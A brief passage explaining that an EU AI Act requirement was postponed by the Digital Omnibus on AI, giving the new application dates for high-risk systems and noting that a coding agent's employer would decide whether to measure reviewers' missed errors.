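The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). An ordinary coding agent probably falls into neither group, so the engineer's employer would have to decide whether to measure how many errors its reviewers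 miss.
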